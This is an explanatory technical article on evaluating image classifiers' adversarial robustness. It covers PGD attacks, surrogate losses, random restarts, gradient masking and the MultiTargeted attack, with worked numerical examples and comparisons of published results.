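# Finding the adversarial examples that single-start PGD misses: targeted losses, diverse starting points and restarts

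## What a PGD attack measures and how it can miss an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In image classification, the best-studied case, the changes can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers who build classifiers to withstand such changes report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts near the original image and changes it step by step to increase the loss, a number that generally grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Each run follows one path from its starting point. If the run finds no error, the tester counts the image as robust, even if a run from another starting point would have found one.

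### The search problem

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. Here z(i) is the logit of class i, x is the original image and y is its true class. The tester fixes a number ε and allows every image x′ in which no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. This set of allowed images is called the perturbation ball. It is shaped like a cube, but it is a ball under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures distance as the largest change to any one pixel.

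Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described robustness as two nested problems. The inner one is to find the worst allowed input:

maximize L(x′, y) over all x′ in the perturbation ball around x

where L is the loss. The outer problem belongs to training: choose the model's parameters so that the average of these maxima is as small as possible. A tester leaves the parameters alone and has only the inner problem to solve, once for every test image.

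A tester cannot try every input. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so its perturbation ball has 2 to the power of 3,072 corners. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contrasts worst-case robustness with ordinary accuracy, which a tester can estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Worst-case robustness cannot be estimated this way, and although it is often computable in theory, it is usually intractable in practice.

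PGD therefore approximates the maximum by repeating one update:

new x′ = Proj[ x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ]

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and the step size α sets how far every pixel moves. The projection Proj moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.

In a two-pixel example, the image has values 0.50 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and ε is 0.03. The first pixel may lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53 and the second from 0.17 to 0.23. The run has reached (0.52, 0.21), where the gradient is (0.7, −0.1), and α is 0.02. The signs of the gradient are +1 and −1, so the step leads to (0.54, 0.19). The first pixel is now outside its range, so the projection sets it back to 0.53, and the run continues from (0.53, 0.19). Both pixels moved by 0.02 before the projection,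 although the loss was seven times as sensitive to the first.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) as testers use it is gradient ascent. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

### The loss that an attack climbs

What the tester wants to know is a yes-or-no matter: does the classifier get x′ wrong? The function that returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the 0-1 loss, is useless for climbing, because it is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is zero. Training meets a related obstacle. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that minimizing the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general, even with no perturbation at all. In both cases researchers put a smoother function in its place, a surrogate loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues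 (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give the two most common ones:

cross-entropy loss = −z(y) + log( sum of exp z(i) over all classes i )

margin loss = −z(y) + ( largest z(i) among the wrong classes )

For each wrong class, the logit difference is that class's logit minus the true class's logit. The margin loss is the largest of these differences. The model misclassifies the input when the margin loss is above zero.

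The two surrogates, margin loss and cross-entropy, can rank perturbations differently. Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image the logits 4, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one. The margin loss is −1 and the cross-entropy is about 0.35. One perturbation changes the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1.0, which causes an error. The margin loss rises to 0.2 and the cross-entropy to 0.86. A second perturbation gives 3.0, 2.9 and 2.9. The classifier is still right and the margin loss is −0.1, but the cross-entropy is 1.03. Cross-entropy therefore ranks the second perturbation above the first, because two wrong classes have come close to the true class without overtaking it. Gowal and colleagues nevertheless found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models, with a slight advantage for the margin loss in some cases. The disagreement need not make the attack miss an error,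 partly because their version checks the 0-1 loss itself after every step and so records an error even if the run later moves away from it.

### Why a failed attack leaves the question open

When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on the input the attack found. A failed attack shows only that the classifier was correct on the inputs the attack tried. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

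Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. The true value counts only the images for which no point in the ball causes an error, while the measured value also includes images whose errors the attack missed. Equivalently, as Goodfellow (2018) notes in *New CleverHans Feature*, counting an image as an error whenever any attack succeeds on it gives a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. The bound also holds for stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks that is the usual standard for reporting.

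Mądry and colleagues' results for a classifier of handwritten digits show how stronger attacks tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. The same classifier was 95.6% accurate under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 91.8% under PGD with 100 steps. Repeating the 100-step attack from 20 random starting points lowered its accuracy to 89.3%. All four figures are valid upper bounds, but only the last comes close to measuring the model's robustness rather than the attack's strength.

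Such bounds vary widely in how loose they are. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares a heavy PGD attack with a gradient-free search, and the two upper bounds differed by more than 22 percentage points on one adversarially trained digit classifier. This is an extreme case because the test measured total distance, whereas the model had been trained against attacks measured by the largest pixel change. But published overestimates are common. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that robustness was still overestimated for 13 defences published after researchers had issued guidelines for such tests.

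A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound, although for most models testers have only attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but add that verification often requires too much computation even for networks of modest size, and that a proof normally covers only the specific images it was applied to.

### Local maxima and basins

When a well-built PGD run misses an error, the main reason is that the gradient describes the loss only near the current point. It gives the direction in which the loss rises from there, but doesn't show whether a higher peak lies beyond a dip. The run climbs until no small step raises the loss further, then stays at that point, which is a local maximum. The set of starting points from which an attack ends at a local maximum is called the basin of that maximum.

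Consider an image with a single pixel, whose change δ may range from −ε to +ε. Let the margin loss have its lowest point at δ = −0.6ε, and let it rise from there to +0.2 at the left end and to −0.4 at the right end. Only the left end is an error. A run that starts to the left of the dip finds it, and a run that starts to the right does not. If the tester draws the starting point uniformly from the interval, the left basin receives it one time in five. In the other four cases the image goes into the table as robust. (A large step can carry a run across a narrow dip, so the basins depend on the step size as well as on the loss.)

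Running PGD for more steps does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues attacked their classifier of small colour photographs with 20 steps of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 56.61%. With 1,000 steps they measured 56.43%, which is only 18 more errors among 10,000 images. The 20-step runs had evidently already nearly reached the highest loss they could from their starting points. Gowal and colleagues later found many more errors, lowering the model's measured robust accuracy to 53.07%, with repeated runs that did not all maximise the same loss.

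Mądry and colleagues had reached a more reassuring conclusion about this landscape. They started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each of a handful of images and ran each attack until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the cross-entropy values at those maxima were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that attacks using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does, though they granted that isolated higher ones might exist.

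The observation is sound, but it does not settle whether single runs miss errors. Robust accuracy depends on which side of a threshold each maximum falls, and for an image near that threshold, even a narrow spread of values can put maxima on both sides. A handful of images is also too few to reveal a problem that affects three or four test images in a hundred.

### Gradient masking is a different failure

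An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not point usefully towards adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that masking may make gradient-based attacks fail without shrinking the set of harmful perturbations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. Some of these defences used operations with no proper derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

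They also list symptoms. A tester should suspect masking if

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- random sampling finds errors that PGD does not;
- a larger ε fails to produce more errors, or an unlimited ε fails to bring accuracy to zero.

The remedy then is a different kind of attack, such as a gradient-free search. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used such searches to reduce the accuracy of several defences to nearly zero.

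There is no sharp border between gradient masking and an ordinary loss surface with several peaks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a spiky loss surface with so many local optima that plain gradient steps were unlikely to succeed. When the evaluators held the defence's random pre-processing fixed, the surface became much smoother, though one significant local optimum remained. Athalye and colleagues believed that Mądry's training method does not mask gradients in this way. If they are right, finding the errors that PGD misses on such models requires choosing better search paths while using the same gradients.

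### What a tester can vary, and what it costs

Gowal and colleagues describe the whole procedure as an inner loop that takes the steps of one run and an outer loop that starts new runs, called restarts. Between runs, a tester can change the surrogate loss, which changes the basins, or the starting point, which may put the run in another basin. The tester also has to divide the computing budget by choosing which images get more runs, and how many. An image needs no more runs once one of them has found an error.

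The optimizer and the step size also matter. Gowal and colleagues advise tuning them, together with the loss, on a single run before adding as many restarts as the compute budget allows. They usually begin tuning with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel, and a step size of 0.1 that falls tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

Gradient evaluations are the unit for measuring an attack's compute. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, multiply the steps per run by the number of runs, because one gradient takes about the same time in every attack of this family. Twenty steps and ten runs require 200 gradient evaluations per image, or two million for 10,000 images if no run stops early. Comparing two attacks that use different numbers of gradient evaluations reveals little about which searches better.

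### The models that recur in the evidence

Much of the published comparison uses three models. Mądry and colleagues trained two of them on new adversarial examples that PGD generated during training, and publicly challenged others to attack them. One classifies MNIST, small grey images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. The other classifies CIFAR-10, colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. Zhang and colleagues trained the third, also on CIFAR-10, with TRADES, a method that rewards correct answers on the original images and penalizes any change in the output between an original and its perturbed version. Its ε of 0.031 is almost the same as 8/255.

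| Model | ε | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under the developers' own PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 runs) |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 84.92% | 56.43% (1,000 steps) |

Mądry's group released more than one set of trained parameters for its CIFAR-10 model, and Gowal and colleagues used one set for some experiments and another for the public leaderboard. Small differences between published robust accuracies can therefore come from the parameters as well as the attack. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points of robust accuracy is one image.

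## How far random restarts go

When a PGD run gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, the simplest remedy is to start again from another point. The tester draws every pixel's starting value uniformly from its allowed range, runs PGD, and repeats with a fresh draw. This takes almost no extra code, so a more elaborate search is worth using only if it finds more errors with the same number of gradient evaluations.

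### The chance of finding an error

Let p be the probability that one run from a uniformly random starting point finds an error on a given image. Roughly, p is the share of the perturbation ball that lies in basins whose maxima are errors. The starting points are independent, so R runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^R, and

chance that at least one of R restarts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^R

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional input where half of the starting points lead uphill to an error and half lead to a harmless maximum. Here p is 0.5, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time. In a harder version, two restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so p is about 0.13 and a tester would need 21 restarts for a 95% chance of success.

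Errors with small basins take far more restarts to find. If p is 0.01, 50 restarts have about a 40% chance of finding the error, and reaching 95% takes about 300. For small p, the number of restarts needed for 95% is close to 3/p, so an image with p = 0.001 needs about 3,000.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failure. After R failed runs, p is unlikely to be much above 3/R, but smaller values remain possible. Twenty runs in a row still fail 5% of the time when p is 0.14, and three runs all fail that often even when p is 0.63.

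### Why the curve flattens too early

A test set mixes images with very different values of p. The expected number of images that still count as robust after R restarts is the number with p = 0, plus the sum of (1 − p)^R over the others. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 4,500 have no error to find (p = 0). Nine runs in ten find an error on another 5,000 (p = 0.9), one in ten on 300 (p = 0.1), and one in a thousand on 200 (p = 0.001).

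| Restarts | Errors still missed, p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 270 | 200 | 54.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 105 | 198 | 48.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 190 | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 181 | 46.8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 45.7% |

The true robust accuracy is 45.0%. After 100 restarts, the search still misses 181 errors, even though the measured value has almost stopped falling. Going from 50 to 100 restarts doubles the compute and lowers it by only 0.1 points. The early restarts removed the images with large p, and nearly all the remaining errors are ones that a single run almost never finds.

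The average value of p doesn't show this. It is 0.82 among the 5,500 images with errors. If each of those images had that value, ten restarts would be expected to miss none, but in the example they miss about 300.

### What well-tuned PGD finds on the standard models

Gowal and colleagues measured how well ordinary PGD can perform with well-chosen settings. They searched over optimizers, step sizes and surrogate losses, and kept the combination that found the most errors.

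| Model | Steps × restarts | Gradient evaluations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.18% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 53.70% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 100 × 50 | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 88.49% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 1,000 × 1,800 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |

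On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, using 900 times as much computation found 67 more errors among 10,000 images. Tuning the attack hardly mattered on this model. The public leaderboard already listed 45.21% accuracy under an attack with 20 steps and 10 restarts, and the tuned attack lowered that by only three images.

Tuning did more on the MNIST model. The leaderboard listed 89.62% for 100 steps and 50 restarts. Better settings lowered this to 89.03%, finding 59 more errors with the same number of gradient evaluations, not counting the tuning itself. Finding the next 54 took 36 times as much computation, and the 28 after that took another tenfold increase. That last increase came entirely from more restarts, so even after 180 long runs per image, more random starting points could still find errors.

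Gowal and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of restarts for four CIFAR-10 models and found that ordinary PGD stagnated. They said this appears to confirm that, for some test images, a random starting point is unlikely to lead to an error. They did not take it as proof that the search was complete.

### Longer runs or more runs

With B gradient evaluations, a tester can do B/K runs of K steps each. Longer runs get closer to a local maximum of the loss, which raises each run's chance of success, p, but the tester can do fewer of them. When p is small, the chance that all R runs fail is about e^(−pR), so it depends on the product pR. Making each run five times as long therefore helps only if it makes p more than five times as large.

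Suppose the budget for one image is 1,000 evaluations. If a run of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.02 and a run of 100 steps with probability 0.05, fifty short runs find the error 64% of the time and ten long runs only 40%. If each short run succeeded with probability 0.005, fifty of them would find the error 22% of the time, and the long runs would be the better choice.

In practice p usually stops growing early. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, on the Mądry and TRADES models with seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and even then the final results were no better. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure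 of an attack's strength.

Two comparisons show roughly how much restarts add. Zhang and colleagues' 1,000-step attack reduced the TRADES model's accuracy to 56.43%, while the tuned attack, which used the same 1,000 evaluations as 50 steps with 20 restarts, reduced it to 54.05%. Some of that 238-image difference is due to tuning. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack was extended to 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, which could shift the result by a point or two but is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

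*WITCHcraft* (2019) proposes adding randomness within a single run by varying PGD's step size at random, on the view that long deterministic runs explore less and less. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over PGD grew with the number of steps. Randomizing the step size avoids the extra computation of starting over, but a single path still has to reach every basin that matters.

Gowal and colleagues consider it unclear how best to split a limited budget between steps and restarts, but the formula shows why they advise tuning on a single run first. When p is small, a setting that doubles p helps as much as doubling the number of restarts, and the tester has to find it only once. The weakness of this advice is that nearly all the errors in a single run come from images with a fairly large p, so the score used for tuning contains little information about the images that later restarts are meant to break.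 A tester with computation to spare can compare the best few settings again, using several restarts for each.

### Defences that failed after thousands of restarts

Restarts had their largest effect in a dispute about logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training classifiers to give pairs of images similar logits. In adversarial logit pairing (ALP), each pair consists of an image and its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing (CLP) uses pairs of unaltered images, and a related method, logit squeezing (LSQ), penalizes large logits. CLP and LSQ were attractive because they avoid the computation needed to generate adversarial examples during training, and CLP seemed competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

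Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested these claims in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. No official CLP or LSQ models existed, so they trained their own, along with ALP models, adversarially trained models and combinations of the two. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images. They searched over the step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. On MNIST, they used the usual ε of 0.3 (76.5/255) and 10,000 restarts.

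| MNIST model | Default PGD: 40 steps of 2.55 levels, 1 run | Tuned PGD: 200 steps of 50 levels, 1 run | Tuned PGD, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP without adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Better settings lowered the LSQ model's measured robust accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The default step of 2.55 levels was too small. A black pixel needs 30 such steps to reach the top of its range, which leaves few steps in a 40-step run for changing direction. A single run of the tuned attack looked reasonably strong, but a tester who stopped there would have credited the model with 39% robust accuracy.

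Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss that each of 10,000 runs reached on single images of the CLP model. They marked a cross-entropy of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, above which the image must be misclassified, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the nine other classes has a higher one. On some images, the runs exceeded this value only from a good starting point. These plots come close to measuring p directly, and they confirm that it can be very small. The 50 LSQ images that the classifier still got right after 10,000 runs may be robust, or their p may be below about 0.0003.

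The order of the models changed too. Adversarial training with ALP looked better than adversarial training alone under the default attack, and still looked 1.1 points better under one tuned run. After 10,000 restarts it was 2.3 points worse. A weak attack can therefore overestimate the robustness of some models more than others and rank them incorrectly.

Current evaluations often use far fewer runs. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use two kinds of attention, the operation a network uses to weigh parts of its input against each other. Using three random starting points per image revealed more errors in every model but did not change their ranking. This is reassuring about errors with large basins, but three runs have only a 3% chance of finding an error with p = 0.01.

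On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 16 brightness levels, tuning the attack lowered accuracy more than adding restarts did. Under the default attack, the LSQ model had 27.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained model had 16.0%. One tuned run reduced these to 7.0% and 7.6%, and 100 restarts reduced them to 1.7% and 6.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of an ALP model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with tuning and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

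Mosbach and colleagues describe the CLP and LSQ results as a form of gradient masking, because the training had filled the loss surface with local maxima without removing the errors. Restarts work against this kind of masking because following the gradient from some starting points still leads to an error. The 10,000 restarts also lowered the adversarially trained MNIST model's accuracy by 4.7 points, so its loss surface also had errors in small basins, though far fewer.

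### Reading a flat restart curve

Testers often run a few more restarts, see no change, and conclude that the attack has converged. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) ran this check on their own defence and on a comparison model trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs. On CIFAR-10, the comparison model's robust accuracy was 53.92% after either one or ten runs of 100 steps, and 53.87% after one run of 1,000 steps. Addepalli and colleagues interpreted the stable results as a sign that PGD had saturated and that gradient masking was absent.

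PGD had indeed saturated, but other attacks could still find errors. An ensemble of six attacks, several of them with other surrogate losses, reduced the same model's accuracy to 49.80%, which is 412 more errors in 10,000 images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, ten restarts had lowered accuracy only from 31.28% to 31.11%, while the ensemble lowered it to 25.16%. Relying on restarts alone would therefore have overstated accuracy by four to six points. Addepalli and colleagues avoided this error in their main comparison by using the ensemble.

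A flat curve has at least three possible explanations. There may be no errors left. The remaining errors may have a small p, in which case more restarts will find them, with about 3/p runs needed for each. Or p may be practically zero for this attack, in which case no feasible number of restarts will help, even though another attack would find the errors easily.

An extreme case of a p near zero comes from Croce and Hein (2019), *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that another group had proposed as a defence. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 90.2% with either of two step sizes. After they divided all the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, the same attack reduced the accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger. Their own attack, which does not depend on the scale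 of the logits, reduced it to 0.3%.

The cause was numerical rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and on a network with very large logits the computer rounds it to zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so the run stays where it started. Restarting such an attack only tries random points in the ball, and measured accuracy stays flat however many adversarial examples there are. Stable accuracy under restarts is therefore no evidence against this kind of gradient masking.

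The number of restarts should be increased by factors rather than by fixed amounts. In the example with 10,000 images, going from 50 to 100 restarts found 11 errors, and going from 100 to 1,000 found 107. Later runs also take less compute than the first ones, because fewer images remain to be attacked. Once the curve has flattened, changing the search while keeping the same budget is a more informative test than adding restarts. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, 180 long restarts of tuned PGD had reduced accuracy to 44.51%. With the same number of gradient evaluations, the MultiTargeted attack, which maximizes the logit difference for a different wrong class at each restart, reduced the number of correctly classified images by another 46.

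## Attacking each wrong class separately

Changing only the surrogate loss exposed the 46 further errors on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, with no extra computation. Ordinary PGD increases the margin loss or the cross-entropy, both of which combine all the wrong classes into one function. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack instead targets one wrong class throughout each run.

### How the attack works

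For a wrong class t, the run maximizes the logit difference

d(t) = z(t) − z(y)

Each step of a run on the margin loss also follows the gradient of the difference between a wrong class's logit and the true class's, but it always picks the wrong class with the largest logit at that step, so the target can change during the run. The other wrong classes don't affect the step's direction, even if moving in a different direction would have put one of them ahead of the true class.

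The attack on one image goes as follows:

1. Take the first wrong class on the list, draw a random starting point in the perturbation ball, and run K steps of PGD on that class's logit difference.
2. After every step, check the classifier's answer. Any wrong answer counts as an error, even if it is not the target class, and ends the attack on this image.
3. If the run finds no error, take the next wrong class and a new starting point.
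4. After the last wrong class, go back to the first and repeat until the budget runs out.

With C classes and N restarts per class, the attack needs K × N × (C − 1) gradient evaluations. On CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong classes per image, 20 restarts per class cost the same as 180 restarts of ordinary PGD. (With a thousand classes the cost becomes prohibitive unless the tester limits the number of targets.)

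Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks using equal amounts of computation, measured this way. They tuned PGD for each model but used the same MultiTargeted setting for every model. That setting was Adam with the step-size schedule they usually start tuning from. The search for PGD also included this setting, so if the comparison favours either attack, it favours PGD.

### A one-pixel example

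The one-dimensional example from the previous section, in which two restarts of PGD succeed 75% of the time, is a linear classifier with three classes. The following numbers reproduce it. Let δ be the change to a single pixel, in units of ε, so that it ranges from −1 to 1. Class 0 is the true class, and the two logit differences are

d(1) = −0.5 + 0.4δ

d(2) = −0.5 − 0.8δ

| δ | d(1) | d(2) | Margin loss | Classifier's answer |
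|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | class 2 (error) |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | correct |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | correct |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | correct |
| 1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −0.1 | correct |

The margin loss is the larger of the two differences and is V-shaped, with its lowest point at δ = 0. A PGD run that starts to the left of this point climbs to the error at δ = −1, while a run that starts to the right climbs along the class 1 difference to δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct. Each run has an even chance of starting on the left, which gives the 75%.

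MultiTargeted also gets two runs. The first targets class 1 and usually finds no error, because class 1 never overtakes the true class. The second targets class 2. Since d(2) rises all the way from right to left, this run reaches the error from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

Replacing the second difference with d(2) = −3.5 − 3.7δ makes the example harder, and PGD then succeeds only 25% of the time. Class 2 now leads class 1 only when δ is below about −0.73, which is 13% of the interval, and the other 87% of starting points lead to the harmless end. MultiTargeted still succeeds every time because d(2) has only one peak, however far class 2 trails class 1 elsewhere.

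Every logit in both versions is linear in the input. PGD fails because the margin loss switches between wrong classes, so even a linear model's loss can have several local maxima.

### Random linear classifiers

Gowal and colleagues used a simulation to check how often this happens. They drew the weights and biases of one-dimensional linear classifiers uniformly between −1 and 1, placed the input at zero with ε = 1, and treated the class with the highest logit there as the true one. They repeated this a million times. With three classes and two restarts, PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where some perturbation caused one, and MultiTargeted found an error in all of them.

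All the misses came from inputs with only one reachable wrong class, meaning one that some perturbation could put ahead of the true class. PGD succeeded on 92.39% of these inputs. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, because even if the margin loss has two peaks, a different wrong class leads at each end of the interval, and both ends are errors. Together with PGD's overall success rate, the 92.39% figure implies that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable wrong class.

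With more classes, PGD also did worse as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. Gowal and colleagues point out that a good classifier has few reachable classes. PGD may therefore miss more of the remaining errors on a more robust model, which is a flaw in a method for measuring robustness. The simulation doesn't show how large this effect is on real networks, since its classifiers had one input and random weights.

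### Why the attack cannot fail on a linear model

The guarantee holds for any number of pixels. It assumes that every logit is a linear function of the pixels (plus a constant) throughout the set of allowed inputs. It also assumes that this set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside it. The usual perturbation ball is convex.

First, a linear logit difference d(t) has no local maximum below its highest value over the allowed inputs. Suppose a run stops at x*, but another allowed input u has a higher value of d(t). The set of allowed inputs is convex, so it contains the whole segment from x* to u. Since d(t) is linear, it rises steadily along that segment, so some points arbitrarily close to x* have higher values, and x* is not a local maximum. Gradient ascent with suitable steps therefore reaches the highest value of d(t) from any starting point.

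In the perturbation ball this maximum has a simple form. If a(i) is the weight of pixel i in d(t), every pixel moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and

highest d(t) = d(t) at the original image + ε · (sum of |a(i)| over all pixels)

The gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD with sign steps of size α gets there in at most 2ε/α steps, rounded up. With an ε of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2 levels, that is eight steps. (The formula ignores the limits at black and white, which only shorten some pixels' ranges.)

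The second step exchanges two maxima. The highest margin loss in the ball is the maximum over all allowed inputs of the largest logit difference, and the order in which one takes the maxima makes no difference:

max over x′ [ max over t of d(t) ] = max over t [ max over x′ of d(t) ]

MultiTargeted computes the right-hand side with one run for each of the C − 1 wrong classes. The best of these runs therefore reaches the highest margin loss in the ball. An input is an error when its margin loss is above zero, so if the ball contains any error, the attack finds one.

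Gowal and colleagues add that the model need not be linear if its logit differences are strictly monotonic. Each pixel has its own range in the perturbation ball, so it is enough if increasing a pixel either always raises a given difference or always lowers it. The difference then has only one local maximum, at a corner of the ball.

### The guarantee does not extend to cross-entropy

Gowal and colleagues state their theorem more broadly than their proof supports. They compare MultiTargeted with PGD on the margin loss "(or cross-entropy loss)" and state that no allowed input has a higher surrogate loss than the one MultiTargeted finds. This is true for the margin loss but can be false for cross-entropy.

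A linear model with two pixels and three classes is enough to show it. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, again from −1 to 1 in units of ε, and let

d(1) = −0.3 + 0.3u − 0.1v

d(2) = −0.3 − 0.1u + 0.3v

The cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp d(1) + exp d(2)). Because the logits are linear, this loss is convex and reaches its maximum at one of the four corners.

| (u, v) | d(1) | d(2) | Cross-entropy | Classifier's answer |
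|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.96 | class 1 (error) |
| (−1, 1) | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.96 | class 2 (error) |
| (1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 | correct |
| (−1, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.79 | correct |

MultiTargeted's two runs end at the two errors. Neither run visits (1, 1), where the cross-entropy is highest but the classifier is correct. PGD on the cross-entropy does worse than chance because the cross-entropy rises with both pixels everywhere in the ball, so every run ends at (1, 1). With small steps, about a quarter of the runs pass through an error on the way, but an attack records it only if it checks the classifier's prediction after every step.

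The correction doesn't matter for measuring robust accuracy, which depends on whether an attack finds errors, not on how high it pushes the cross-entropy. On a locally linear model, MultiTargeted finds an error whenever one exists, regardless of which loss the competing attack maximizes. "Stronger" in the theorem should be "at least as strong", since PGD may find the same errors.

### Networks that are not linear

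Deep networks are not linear, so the theorem applies to them only as an approximation near each image. Gowal and colleagues argue that the guarantee also holds for a deep network if the logits it can produce from inputs in the ball form a convex set, but this condition is too weak. In a two-class model with one pixel and a fixed true-class logit, the other logit covers an interval, which is convex, but it may rise and fall several times as the pixel changes, and a run can stop at any of the peaks. The proof requires that each logit difference, as a function of the pixels, have no local maximum lower than its global maximum in the ball. Their formal theorem for deep models does assume local linearity and is sound for the margin loss.

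They also give a counterexample with a linear model, two input dimensions and three classes, where the set of allowed inputs is not convex. In one arrangement, PGD on the margin loss reaches the worst point from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. When the input is shifted slightly, MultiTargeted does better.

Fixing the target class can make a run miss an error that a run on the margin loss might find. Suppose the allowed set is a horizontal strip with a vertical strip rising from its right end, and the error is at the top of the vertical strip. A run that targets the class predicted there moves straight up, so if it starts on the left, it stops at the upper edge of the horizontal strip. A run on the margin loss may first follow a different class, whose logit difference increases to the right and slightly upwards. This takes the run into the vertical strip, where the class predicted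 at the error comes to have the largest logit of the wrong classes, and the run then follows that class to the top.

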